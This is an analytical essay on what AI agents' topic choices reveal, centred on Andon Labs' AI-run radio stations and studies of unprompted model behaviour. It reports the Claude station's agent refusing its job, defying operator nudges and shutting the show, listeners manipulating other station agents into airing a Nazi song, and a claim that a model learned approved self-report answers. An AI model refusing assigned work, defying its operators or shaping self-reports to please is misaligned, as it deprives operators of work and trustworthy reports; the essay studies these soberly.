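The Claude station became famous for political activism, which much of the press attributed to the wrong model. The station was running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus 4.7, and its activist period ended before Opus 4.7 took over. Andon Labs opens its report with a list of the models that were running the stations in May. ThePrint's *Four chatbots ran radio stations for months. 'DJ Claude' tried to quit* (2026), Gizmodo's *An Experiment Put LLMs in Charge of Radio Stations* and Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities* name only Opus 4.7 as the Claude station's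 model. The Decoder correctly identifies Haiku 4.5, though it attributes Gemini 3 Pro's first week on air to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A follow-up test of the activism these stories describe would need to use Haiku 4.5 rather than Opus 4.7.

### One shooting on four stations

In January 2026, agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and protests followed.

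The Claude station began covering the story immediately and continued for weeks. It named Good and condemned the White House. On 8 January it played Lucy Dacus's "Night Shift" four times, with commentary about "the sacred work of showing up". By the next day it had spent the rest of its money on songs that suited the story, including Marvin Gaye's "What's Going On", Bob Marley's "Get Up, Stand Up" and Pete Seeger's "Solidarity Forever". It introduced Katy Perry's "Roar" with news of tear gas in the streets and called it a song about refusing to be silent. Shortly before a large strike in Minneapolis on 23 January, it appealed to federal agents to refuse their orders. The station's use of the word "accountability" rose from 21 to 6,383 times a day.

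The Gemini station also covered the shooting, but in its own corporate jargon. Phrases such as "structural recalibration" and "visceral anchors" had appeared after Gemini 3 Flash replaced Gemini 3 Pro in December. The station first used the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" on 6 January. Andon Labs counted it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January, while the Claude station was turning to protest. By February every commentary had the same paragraph structure and sign-off, and used one of eight show names depending on the time of day. In about 4,461 broadcasts that month, the station mentioned only one real-world entity.

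The GPT station barely mentioned the shooting. Gizmodo writes that the station "latched on to tragedy" and spent several broadcasts on the case without naming Good or giving any details. The claim that it latched on to the tragedy is hard to reconcile with the counts. The station mentioned real political entities 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times, whereas each of the other three passed 100 on several days. It talked about records instead, often giving the producer and year of release, and broadcast small literary scenes, including an unsent postcard to a stairwell window "that only gives you one rectangle of sky".

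The Grok station missed the story. It covered other subjects, chiefly UFOs, and one segment joked about the registration of an "aliens dot gov" web address, so the agent was apparently picking up some news. For 84 days it also reported about every three minutes that the weather was 56 degrees with clear skies, for a total of some 40,000 identical reports.

### Topic, frame and breakdown

The four stations differed in whether they covered the shooting, how they presented it and whether they were still working properly. These differences do not amount to four editorial positions, one radical, one corporate, one discreet and one oblivious, because only the first difference is a choice of topic.

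The Claude, Gemini and GPT stations all talked about the story, so all three agents must have found it. Differences in access to the story therefore can't explain why one station returned to it for weeks and another hardly mentioned it. The Grok station is harder to judge, because its agent's searches may never have returned the story.

The Claude station stands out for how persistently it covered the shooting and how much other material the agent bent to fit the story. The decision to cover it was understandable, since the shooting was major news and plenty of human stations covered it too. GPT's near-silence was also unsurprising for a music station.

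That second part is framing. The station's coverage had all four elements of Entman's definition: federal force was the problem, the agents and the White House were the cause, the killing was a moral wrong, and the remedy was for agents to disobey and for listeners to stand up to them. The station also applied this frame to songs with no connection to Minneapolis, such as Queen's "Under Pressure". A station that discussed the shooting just as often but defended the agents would have had the same first-level agenda. GPT's omission of Good's name is also a framing decision.

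The Gemini station had broken down in February and mentioned almost nothing in the outside world, so we can't infer from its lack of immigration coverage how the model ranked immigration against other subjects. On several days in other months, the same station made more than 100 political mentions. It would look like the least political of the four stations in a sample taken only in February, but much more political than GPT in a sample from one of those other days.

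Grok had trouble separating its internal reasoning from what it was supposed to broadcast. Typesetting code leaked into the programmes, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". After the switch to Grok 4.3, the station sounded more human when it spoke, but only about 3% of its 5,404 messages, or roughly 160, contained any spoken text, according to The Decoder. In May, listeners in lukaspetersson's thread found the station repeating a single sentence introducing Miles Davis's "All Blues", and it was still repeating it five hours later. If a station in that state doesn't mention a shooting, its silence doesn't show that the agent judged the shooting unimportant.

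The best-documented choice of topic in the experiment was Gemini 3 Pro's turn to historical disasters. In its first days it was probably the best DJ of the four, with warm and well-informed introductions to Beatles songs. After 96 hours it began describing disasters and following each with a pop song that matched it. It gave the wind speed, storm surge and estimated 500,000 deaths of the 1970 Bhola cyclone in East Pakistan, then played "Timber" by Pitbull and Ke$ha. The match was deliberate, since the agent noted in its written reasoning that the song's theme was trees falling. As Mr. Gates's notes illustrate, a stated reason may not be the real one, but here the reason fit the broadcast. Nobody had asked for disasters, the output was coherent, and the theme had a clear start. But Andon Labs replaced the model on 17 December, at most a few days later, so it is unknown whether the theme would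 have lasted.

### What the word counts measure

The station's use of the word "accountability" rose to 6,383 times a day, or once every 13.5 seconds. Someone talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would say 216,000 words in a day, and "accountability" would have to be 3% of them. The station also played music. If it talked for a quarter of the time at that rate, the word would have made up about 12% of everything it said.

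Either the station had by then broken down into repetition, much as Gemini's had, or the count includes text that the agent wrote but never broadcast. There is some reason to suspect the second explanation, because Andon Labs also counted emphatic capitals in words such as "REAL" and "CONFIRMED", which rose from 20 just after Good's death to 1,390 by the middle of February. Listeners can't hear capital letters, so that count at least must come from the agent's written output.

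Raw counts also rise when a station talks more. If the Claude station had tripled its commentary and changed nothing else, its count of "accountability" would have tripled too. If the count covers only speech, a rise of about 300 times is too big for extra talk to explain fully, because even a station talking non-stop by the end would have had to start from less than five minutes of talk a day. If the count includes unbroadcast text, that limit doesn't apply, and some of the growth could come from the agent writing far more than it broadcast. A rate per thousand words would have removed much of this doubt.

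Comparisons between stations have the same problem. GPT's 1.3 political mentions a day may partly reflect how little it said. Its most favorable statistic, a vocabulary diversity of 35%, is the number of different words divided by the total number of words (the type-token ratio). This ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep recurring while new ones become rare, so a station that says less will tend to score higher even if its DJ's vocabulary is no wider.

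The size of the contrast between Claude and GPT is therefore unknown, but there is still a contrast. The quoted broadcasts clearly differ in kind. The gap in political mentions is also large, with 11 on GPT's busiest day and more than 100 on several days elsewhere.

### One run of each model

Andon Labs ran each station once. A reader in lukaspetersson's thread, jablongo, objected that the results could therefore be "random noise", with each station arriving at its themes by a random walk. Another reader wondered whether two separate Claudes would have developed similar personalities.

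The objection is serious. Suppose the models did not differ at all, and every station had a one-in-four chance of turning activist. Exactly one of the four would then do so 42% of the time, so the observed result is the most likely outcome even if the choice of model makes no difference. Half a year of daily broadcasts does little to answer the objection, because each day's output depended on the days before it. A small early difference could have grown until it dominated the station, as with the feedback from past output described earlier.

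Running more copies of each station would have made it much easier to rule out chance. For example, there could have been three copies of each station, twelve in all. If three of the twelve had turned activist, the probability of all three being Claude's by chance alone would have been 1 in 220.

The opening instruction may also have exaggerated the differences between the stations. It told each agent to develop its own radio personality, so an agent that settled on a strong, distinctive theme was doing what Andon Labs had asked. A rule to read the day's headlines in a neutral tone might have made the four stations much more similar. It is difficult to know what else the agents saw, because Andon Labs has not published its code or full prompts, and its report quotes the opening instruction with an ellipsis in the middle.

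### What else changed along the way

The Claude station's agent repeatedly tried to stop broadcasting, saying that working 24 hours a day was inhumane, so Andon Labs added automatic messages, for this station only, encouraging it to continue. The agent began to treat these messages as coming from an authority figure and became more defiant. On 4 March it announced that it was closing the show after sixteen hours of "essentially complete silence" from listeners, complained about the system's constant nudges and directed its audience to organisations that help detained immigrants.

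By then the model was reacting partly to the messages, and no other station had anything comparable. The messages explain the rebellion in March better than they explain the protest songs in January, but any comparison that covers the whole half-year mixes the two episodes.

Opus 4.7 replaced Haiku 4.5 at the station in April, and The Decoder reports that the station has been more stable since. A listener who tuned in around the May launch heard "a lot of union protest music with commentary", including the history of the 1931 labour song "Which Side Are You On?". The two Claude models may share a leaning. But Haiku 4.5 had spent its money on protest songs, so Opus 4.7 may also have played them because they were in the small library it inherited. This makes the change of model an imperfect natural experiment. Purchases remain after a model is replaced, and they could keep a topic on air long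 after the original reason for it has gone.

As a third cause, the listener suspected that the Claude agent was easy to steer towards politics. Shimabukuro (2026), summarising a July follow-up by Andon Labs, reports that the stations had almost no audience until the May launch, when thousands of people arrived, some intent on manipulating the DJs. After somebody paid the Grok station one dollar, the agent treated them as a major sponsor and mentioned them 131 times. Others persuaded the Gemini agent to switch languages and once to play a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised.

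From May onwards, then, listeners partly influenced the stations' topics. The January coverage is better evidence of the stations' own choices, because hardly anyone was listening. For the same reason, it can't have had much influence on anyone's view of what mattered. The Claude station later became the most popular of the four, with 41% of listening time by early July, but Andon Labs connects this with the station's warmth towards individual listeners, and the figure covers only the period after the launch.

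### "Probably arbitrary"

According to The Decoder, Andon Labs calls the Claude station's fixation on the shooting "probably arbitrary" and thinks a different news cycle would have led to the same radicalisation over another cause.

Claude Haiku 4.5 may have chosen the particular story arbitrarily, because it would have taken up some cause and Minneapolis was in the news. If so, its months of immigration coverage reveal little about what it prefers to cover. This explanation seems plausible, especially given how quickly Gemini's station adopted a meaningless catchphrase in the same week. Both stations may have been amplifying whatever was already in their context, which in Claude's case included a real event.

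The other claim, that Haiku would have become radical about something, is about the model's disposition, which a single run can't establish. Gizmodo mentions a separate project in which agents running on Claude responded to poor working conditions by challenging authority and advocating for labour power. This gives the claim some support, but it fits the radio agent's attempts to quit better than its reaction to a stranger's death.

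Even the interest in unions may have come from the news. The Minneapolis protests included a strike, and "Solidarity Forever", a union anthem, was in the station's library by 9 January. After weeks of broadcasting about workers standing together, the agent could have applied the same ideas to its own schedule. If so, the shooting led to the labour activism, and without it the agent might never have tried to quit. One test would be to replay those weeks to several fresh copies of Haiku 4.5, keeping the shooting in the news for half of them and removing it for the rest. This would show whether the radicalism depended on that story, could have come from a similar one, or would have developed without either.

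## What topic choices can reveal about a model

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to choose in a certain way across prompts, sources and settings. An AI publisher's record may show that it keeps writing about housing, but to say that its model is disposed towards housing is to predict that the same model would favour housing under other instructions, with other sources and with an empty memory. One outlet with one set-up can't establish that, however long it runs, which is why half a year of Andon FM settled so little about Claude Haiku 4.5.

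Several other explanations would produce the same record. The table pairs each with a comparison that could rule it out.

| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Reword them and change nothing else | The topic survives every wording |
| An assigned persona | Remove the persona | The topic stays |
| The candidate pool | Give several models the same sources, then change the sources | One model favours the topic whatever its share of the sources |
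| Earlier output in the context | Clear the memory and start again | The topic comes back |
| Audience signals | Hide replies, traffic and payments, or invent them | The topic doesn't follow them |
| Beliefs about what people expect an AI to say | Remove signs of a test and reminders that the writer is an AI | The topic is as common as before |
| Chance | Repeat the run | Most runs arrive at the topic |

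A comparison can help decide between explanations of a model's topic choices only if they predict different results. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with a real leaning towards housing would write about it in 90% of runs, while a model that was merely continuing a housing-heavy archive would do so in 80%. Another housing story then favours the leaning by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1 to 1. If the operator clears the archive, the second figure might fall to 20%. Each housing story from a fresh start would then favour the leaning by 4.5 to 1, and three in a row by about 91 to 1. A few restarts can therefore be more informative than months of extra output.

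Running different models on the same sources shows whether only one of them picks a given topic. It can't rule out a leaning, because several models may share it. If every model picks housing from the same feeds, either they all lean toward housing or the feeds are full of it, and finding out which requires changing the feeds.

### Two copies of one model

The best-known experiment in free choice comes from the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model). Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or stretches of empty space.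 The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations that Anthropic analysed, an average of about 96 times in each. Anthropic calls the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor (a state that conversations tend to settle into) and reports that it emerged without intentional training. An Anthropic researcher who read the transcripts said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that every one seemed to follow a very similar pattern.

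With 200 runs, chance is not a serious explanation, but the model's earlier output is. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they hadn't reached the spiritual phase. So the interest in consciousness appears with almost no prior context, while the mysticism needs a long context full of the model's own enthusiasm. Someone who read only the last few turns of a long conversation would think the model had much odder interests than it shows at the start.

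Instructions can also make a theme less common without eliminating it. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, which gave the model particular tasks or roles, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

Averages from these transcripts can mislead. The spiral emoji appeared 15 times per conversation on average, or about 3,000 times in all, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation.

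In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations, with no assigned task, between copies of each of seven other models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned to spiritual themes before the halfway point and kept to them. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. The attractor therefore isn't limited to Anthropic's models, and not all of them show it. A model's developer is a poor guide to whether it will turn to these themes. One reservation is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the conversations, including its own.

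In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial questions for 20 turns. They assigned the questions, so the experiment concerns how models discuss a topic rather than which one they pick. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average for the question. By this measure, the debates started out similar and then diverged according to which model was debating. The same thing happened when the models had neutral roles instead of supporter and opponent. When the researchers ran selected debates three times, the runs ended in similar places.

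Their headline statistic is less convincing than the plots and the repeated runs. It is the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbouring model, divided by the spread of the model's own final replies. Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as separation, and the values run from 1.50 to 4.08. But the numerator includes the model's own spread, so the ratio can't fall below 1, and two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2.

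When two different models debated, each moved towards the other, though not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners and moved little itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. In a newsroom where agents running on different models talk before choosing a story, the choice may reflect the more influential model, even if another one writes the article.

### Agents left without a task

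In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested single agents, with three runs of ten cycles for each of six models. The final response of each cycle became a private note that opened the next. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. Their instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

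Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns: carrying out projects, running experiments on the agent's own thinking, and philosophising about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
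| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

Three of the six models followed the same pattern every time. If the 18 labels had been assigned to the models at random, three or more models would have been that consistent only about 1% of the time. Andon Labs ran each station only once, so its results could not show whether a model's pattern would recur.

The instructions could explain why self-examination was popular across the group. In every run, the agents read that they were "autonomous", that they existed in cycles, that their memories persisted and that an operator hosted the system. Describing such a strange kind of existence to an agent could easily lead it to write about the subject. Because the wording was the same for every model, it can't account for the differences between them.

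The operator's involvement also makes topic choices harder to interpret. The three models that never settled on a project sent the operator the most messages, and the replies sometimes changed their direction. One Opus agent asked about the "win condition" of their interaction. The operator answered that the game wasn't infinite because the operator was mortal, and the agent ended its run by concluding that scarcity creates significance. Perhaps philosophical agents simply ask more questions, but finding out would require a run with canned replies.

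Szeider's patterns also describe how agents work more than which topics they choose. One o3 agent began with ant colonies and ended up debugging an algorithm that used "negative pheromones", while a GPT-5 agent built a system for managing personal knowledge. Both count as projects, so knowing that a model tends to choose projects wouldn't help predict whether its news site would cover housing or crime.

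### Blank pages, tools and fixed lists

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a larger successor, covers 20 models from ten providers. Each model wrote 20 essays on topics of its choice. An annotating model labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative". The topics varied more than the tone. Memory was the most common, with 38 essays, followed by attention, with 28.

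The same models were then given up to ten turns of free time with a command line and web access, and their choices diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures such as Mandelbrot sets, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Some of the introspection in other experiments may come from having nothing else to work with, since Szeider's agents had no web search and the paired Claudes could only talk to each other. What a model writes without outside material is weak evidence of what it would publish if it were given the day's news.

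Wang and colleagues also tested choices from a known pool. They gave each model 900 pairs of questions from ten categories and had it choose one question from each pair to answer. Nine categories came from users of the website Quora. For the tenth, called "leisure", a language model generated questions that would elicit text similar to the models' free writing. Leisure questions ranked highest for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points on the Elo scale, a rating system best known from chess. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points. A 600-point gap means that the higher-rated option is chosen 97% of the time.

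This is some of the best evidence for a disposition in these experiments, because a theme from one setting predicted choices in a very different one. However, a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the rest, and the models generally preferred well-written questions. Their apparent preference for abstract reflection may therefore be partly a preference for good writing. Machine-written questions about practical topics, such as printers and mortgages, would have been a useful control.

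The order of the options also mattered. Six of the 20 models had a position bias strong enough to make them choose the option in one position at least 76% of the time when two options were otherwise equal. Wang and colleagues corrected for this bias. An AI publisher that always loads its feeds in the same order could easily mistake it for an interest in whatever the favoured feed covers, but could detect it by shuffling the feeds.

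Anthropic had used a similar design for Claude Opus 4, asking it to choose between pairs of tasks that varied in difficulty, impact, type and topic. It also compared each task with a baseline of options such as "Do nothing". The model ranked 87.2% of harmful tasks below that baseline, compared with 7.9% of tasks with positive impact. It preferred free-choice tasks to prescribed ones but had no consistent preference between topics.

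That last result seems inconsistent with the 200 conversations that all mentioned consciousness. The topic categories, such as science and humanities, were broad and could have hidden a narrow interest. The interest may also depend on the situation, with two AIs discussing being AIs when they have nothing to do. Later system cards don't help much. According to Wang and colleagues, the preference findings in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos concern harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency, which are not subjects a news site could cover.

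### What a change of wording does

Anthropic's phrase "complete freedom" could itself prompt thoughts about freedom. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) guards against this by using three versions of the question, from "talk about anything you want" to one that mentions complete freedom, and submitting each 100 times per model. A theme that appeared only with the third version would reflect the wording more than the model.

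Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 samples from 16 open models, using 36 neutral openings such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down." They left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's. With the template, the models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss. Without it, they wrote about a very wide range of topics, and the most common ones differed by model family. Programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. Literature was Llama's most frequent category, at 9.1%. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of samples, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS.

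The same models can thus appear to have broad interests or none, depending on formatting that readers never see. An AI publisher's agents run with such formatting and usually with long instructions too, so the raw tendencies that Kwon and Zou measured may never appear in what they publish.

A persona of only a few words can also change a model's outlook. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a survey of 42 questions on subjects such as human nature, truth and society, first without instructions and then after one sentence assigning an identity. "You are a philosopher" changed relatively few answers, one of them towards a spiritual view of reality. "You are a tax accountant" changed more, and adding that the accountant helped clients evade taxes changed the most. The identities had little effect on a second questionnaire, about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Some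 answers therefore depend on the role much more than others do, and the same is probably true of topics. If the "skeptical" city hall reporter at The Dissent wrote many stories about waste, researchers would need to test it without that adjective before attributing the pattern to its model.

### Claude's Corner

Claude Opus 3 got its own newsletter in February 2026, after Anthropic retired it on 5 January. Before the retirement, Anthropic held "retirement interviews" to elicit the model's perspective and preferences. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that, when asked about its preferences, the model expressed an interest in exploring topics it was passionate about and sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside of answering people's queries. Anthropic then suggested a blog, and the model agreed "enthusiastically".

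Anthropic planned to post weekly essays for at least three months. It would review and post them by hand without editing, and would veto one only for strong reasons. It also planned to vary how it generated them. The options included very minimal prompting, putting past entries in the context, and giving access to news or updates about Anthropic. These options are directly relevant to three of the rival explanations: instructions, earlier output and the candidate pool.

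The first essay was called "Greetings from the Other Side (of the AI frontier)". Engadget's *Like so many other retirees, Claude Opus 3 now has a Substack* (2026) reports that the model introduced itself, reflected on what retirement means for an AI, and wrote that it didn't know whether it had genuine sentience or emotions. Reletter's *Claude Opus 3*, a newsletter directory entry, lists three posts. Two date from around the launch, and the third, "Grappling with authenticity and purpose in an uncertain existence", appeared at least a month later. The newsletter therefore continued after its launch, but apparently not weekly, though the directory may have missed posts. The entry doesn't show whether the newsletter lasted the planned three months.

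Opus 3's choice to write about its own existence does not show that it cares most about that topic. Anthropic warns that the specific context, the model's confidence that the interaction is legitimate, and its trust in the company can all bias its answers in interviews. The same problems affect the essays. A model that has just discussed its retirement, and is now writing as a retired AI, has an obvious subject. Anthropic also chose Opus 3 for this treatment partly because of its character, which the company describes as "prone to philosophical monologues", and predicted philosophical musings before the series began. The essays do confirm that the model still writes as it used to, which is a more modest finding.

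A model may also choose a topic because people expect an AI to write about it. Novels, films and essays are full of machines that wonder whether they are conscious, and a model may write what such a character would write. Training can add the developer's expectations. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 3* interprets Anthropic's welfare tests as a sign that Claude Opus 4.7 had "learned to give approved answers on self-reports". A model's answers can also shift with the documents available to it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that this newer model put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41%, and at 15 to 35% after it had access to a draft of its system card and internal documents. If a few documents can change such an estimate that much, a retirement interview could influence a model's choice of essay topic.

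Two further runs would help show how much the situation shaped the essays. Anthropic could offer Opus 3 a column with no mention of retirement or of being an AI, and could give another model the retired-AI column. If the second model wrote much the same essays, the situation would explain them better than anything particular to Opus 3. The planned variations would be of limited help, because thirteen weekly essays divided among three kinds of prompt leave about four of each, and essays written when the model can see its past entries aren't independent of one another.

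The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* raises a different objection, that such projects encourage vulnerable people to attribute a mind to a chatbot. A first-person newsletter does make the strongest interpretation of its topics seem the natural one.

### Values, character or common text

Even if a topic survived every comparison in the table, we still wouldn't know what kind of tendency produced it. Wang and colleagues make the most ambitious case, arguing that AI models have preferences of their own which training objectives don't easily explain. Developers reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models chose the shorter of two tedious jobs, such as converting temperatures, more readily than they chose the shorter of two creative jobs with the same output lengths. This difference was larger in more capable models, which were also less likely to make circular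 choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A (a correlation of −0.67 with capability on the Quora questions). Because a model had to start on whatever it picked, its choice was an action as well as a stated preference.

One reply is that these are features of a trained character. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then post-train it to behave as a helpful assistant, and the second stage has effects that nobody planned. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do, while the post-trained version rated it significantly lower on all three. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares base and post-trained models on vague requests such as "Think of a food", and suggests that the post-trained one may be more opinionated in its choice of topic. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that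 they had no base models to compare. Their term "emergent" therefore means only that they don't see a cause in training, and they haven't shown that there isn't one.

Another reply is that topic choices may reflect common training text rather than a model's values. Qwen models, left to themselves, often produce multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that the training data contained a great many of them. Szeider likewise attributes the agents' philosophising to human-written text. This explanation works well for habits that many models share, but less well for differences between models that were presumably trained on much of the same internet text, unless their developers mixed the material in very different proportions.

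Defenders of the values interpretation can answer that an origin in training doesn't rule out values, since people also get their interests from their upbringing and reading. That seems right, so "trained character" explains a disposition rather than ruling one out. But a disposition isn't necessarily a value. Someone who writes about housing because they value public knowledge of housing problems would respond if that reason went away. An experimenter could test this by telling an agent that ten other outlets had covered housing thoroughly that week and that none had covered the buses. An agent that wants an informed public ought to switch topics, while one continuing a familiar kind of text probably wouldn't. The experiments described here didn't include this test, so for now they are much better evidence of dispositions, mostly in tone and manner, than of values.

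Whether an agent neglects the buses out of conviction or habit makes little immediate difference to a site's readers, who get too little bus coverage either way. It matters to an operator who wants to fix the problem. An instruction that supplies a missing reason might correct an agent that acts from conviction, while one that acts from habit might need different sources or a shorter memory.

### When silence means something

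Omissions are harder to interpret than repeated topics because their significance depends on what the agent could have chosen. Suppose an agent publishes 50 items and none is about prisons. If it picks without regard to topic and prisons make up 1% of a large candidate pool, the chance of this happening is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If prisons make up 10%, the chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The omission is strong evidence of avoidance in the second case but not the first, so interpreting it requires knowing the topic's share of the pool.

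Forced choices solve this by fixing the pool of options. Wang and colleagues offered every category 180 times, so the low ratings that all 20 models gave to requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations reflect real avoidance. In a larger set of questions, the models also avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking, which lowered a question's rating by about 310 points. An AI publisher with the same tendency might pass over stories that its readers or operator would rather not hear. The experiment used questions, not news items, so an operator would have to test this with real candidate stories.

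An agent's not doing something is stronger evidence about the model when the agent had the means to do it. Szeider reports that no agent asked for more capabilities, although every agent could message the operator and most did. None tried to persist beyond the end of its session either, but that is much weaker evidence because the agents had no tools for acting outside the system.

A model that rarely chooses a topic doesn't necessarily handle it badly. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of its samples in Kwon and Zou's study, the lowest rate of the four families, but it doesn't necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks. If such a model never covered the courts, its operator might not need to replace it. Adding court filings to its sources would be easier to try first, and would also show whether the model had been avoiding the courts or had never had them to choose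 from.

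## Whether many agents settle on the same topics

A site that never covers the courts does little harm if other sites do cover them. Suppose a thousand local sites each have a 1% chance of covering a certain problem in a given month. If they choose independently, the chance that none of them covers it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If they all run on the same model, read the same feeds and always make the same choice, that chance is 99%. The expected number of stories is ten in both cases, so the sites' long-run averages would be the same.

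Real outlets fall between these extremes, but even slight agreement between them makes coverage vary much more. If any two outlets' choices have a correlation of ρ, the share of N outlets covering a topic varies as much as it would among N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent outlets. With ρ = 0.05, a thousand outlets are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. A subject could therefore go largely uncovered even though no single outlet had much influence.

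There are too few AI publishers to measure this directly. The nearest evidence comes from social networks whose members are all AI agents.

### What agents post about

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a copy of Reddit for AI agents, where people are only supposed to watch. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorted posts from the whole platform by topic, and *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) sorted those from its scientific discussions. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) sorted posts by topic on Chirper, an older network resembling X, where most agents start with an assigned personality called a backstory. All three studies used software that groups texts with similar meanings.

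| | Li and colleagues | Wieczorek | Hashemi and Macy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Moltbook | Moltbook, science threads | Chirper |
| Period | Launch to 4 February 2026 | Collected 25 and 26 February 2026 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Sample | 106,136 English posts | 357 posts, 2,526 replies | 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents |
| Grouping | 150 clusters of titles, sorted by hand into six themes | 18 topics, the largest then split into 42 | 89 topics in posts, 46 in backstories |
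| Prominent topics | Agents' identity and consciousness (30.9%), code and infrastructure (22.0%), crypto markets (18.0%) | Agents' identity and memory | Yellowstone Park, cats, AI versus humans, conspiracy theories |

The remaining Moltbook themes were greetings and community rituals, security threats, and helping humans. Nearly everything concerned the agents, their software, their money or the platform. However, the six themes cover all 106,136 posts, with no "other" category, so a post on an unrelated subject such as football would have been counted under one of them. A theme's share of posts also doesn't show how many agents chose it. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that the most active 1% of agents in five Moltbook communities wrote 47.7% of the content, compared with 13.5% for the most active 1% of users in the matching Reddit communities.

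Wieczorek's result looks more extreme. The software put 2,752 of 3,167 pieces of text into the identity and memory topic, but the published topic counts add up to 3,675, so the topic's true share could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The label is also too narrow, since the subtopics Wieczorek found within it included philosophy of mind, quantum theory, cancer research and Chinese literature, and 867 pieces fitted none of the subtopics. Self-description was clearly common, even in threads found by searching for words such as "experiment" and "theory", but much of the topic was about something else.

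On Chirper, agents' posts resembled their backstories less over time. Yellowstone became one of the most popular subjects, although it had little connection with the backstories, and much of the content about it was made up. Agents that followed one another also grew more alike, with their similarity rising about sixfold over a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Hashemi and Macy regard this as evidence of social influence. They may be right, but the agents could also look up a common list of trending posts, and a change in the model behind the site would have affected them all. The rise in the number of topics, from 46 in the backstories to 89 in the posts, is weak evidence of growing variety, because 7 million posts can cover far more topics than some 27,000 short backstories.

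### How much came from the owners

People could influence Moltbook more than its design implied. An unsecured database let outsiders post as any agent, and about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents that the platform claimed. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often owners intervened during the first two weeks. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent's posts become less regular when a person tells it to post immediately. Li measured this irregularity for 9,838 agents with at least five posts, dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between each agent's posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3% of agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the other 29.9% as unclear.

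The measure probably overstates human influence. An agent that posts every four hours for five days, then misses two days because its owner's laptop is off, scores about 1.4. Moltbook's 44-hour shutdown in early February would have had the same effect on an agent active before and after it, unless the calculation excludes that gap. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists other causes of irregular posting that don't involve human influence, including replies to mentions, failed requests and agents that wake up but decide not to post.

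Li uses the shutdown to check the method, but gives two incompatible explanations for which agents posted after the restart. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of those active in the first six hours, which Li attributes to scheduled agents having to wait for their owners to log them back in. The share of regular posters then rose to 47.9% over the next few days, which Li attributes to scheduled agents not needing their owners to do this.

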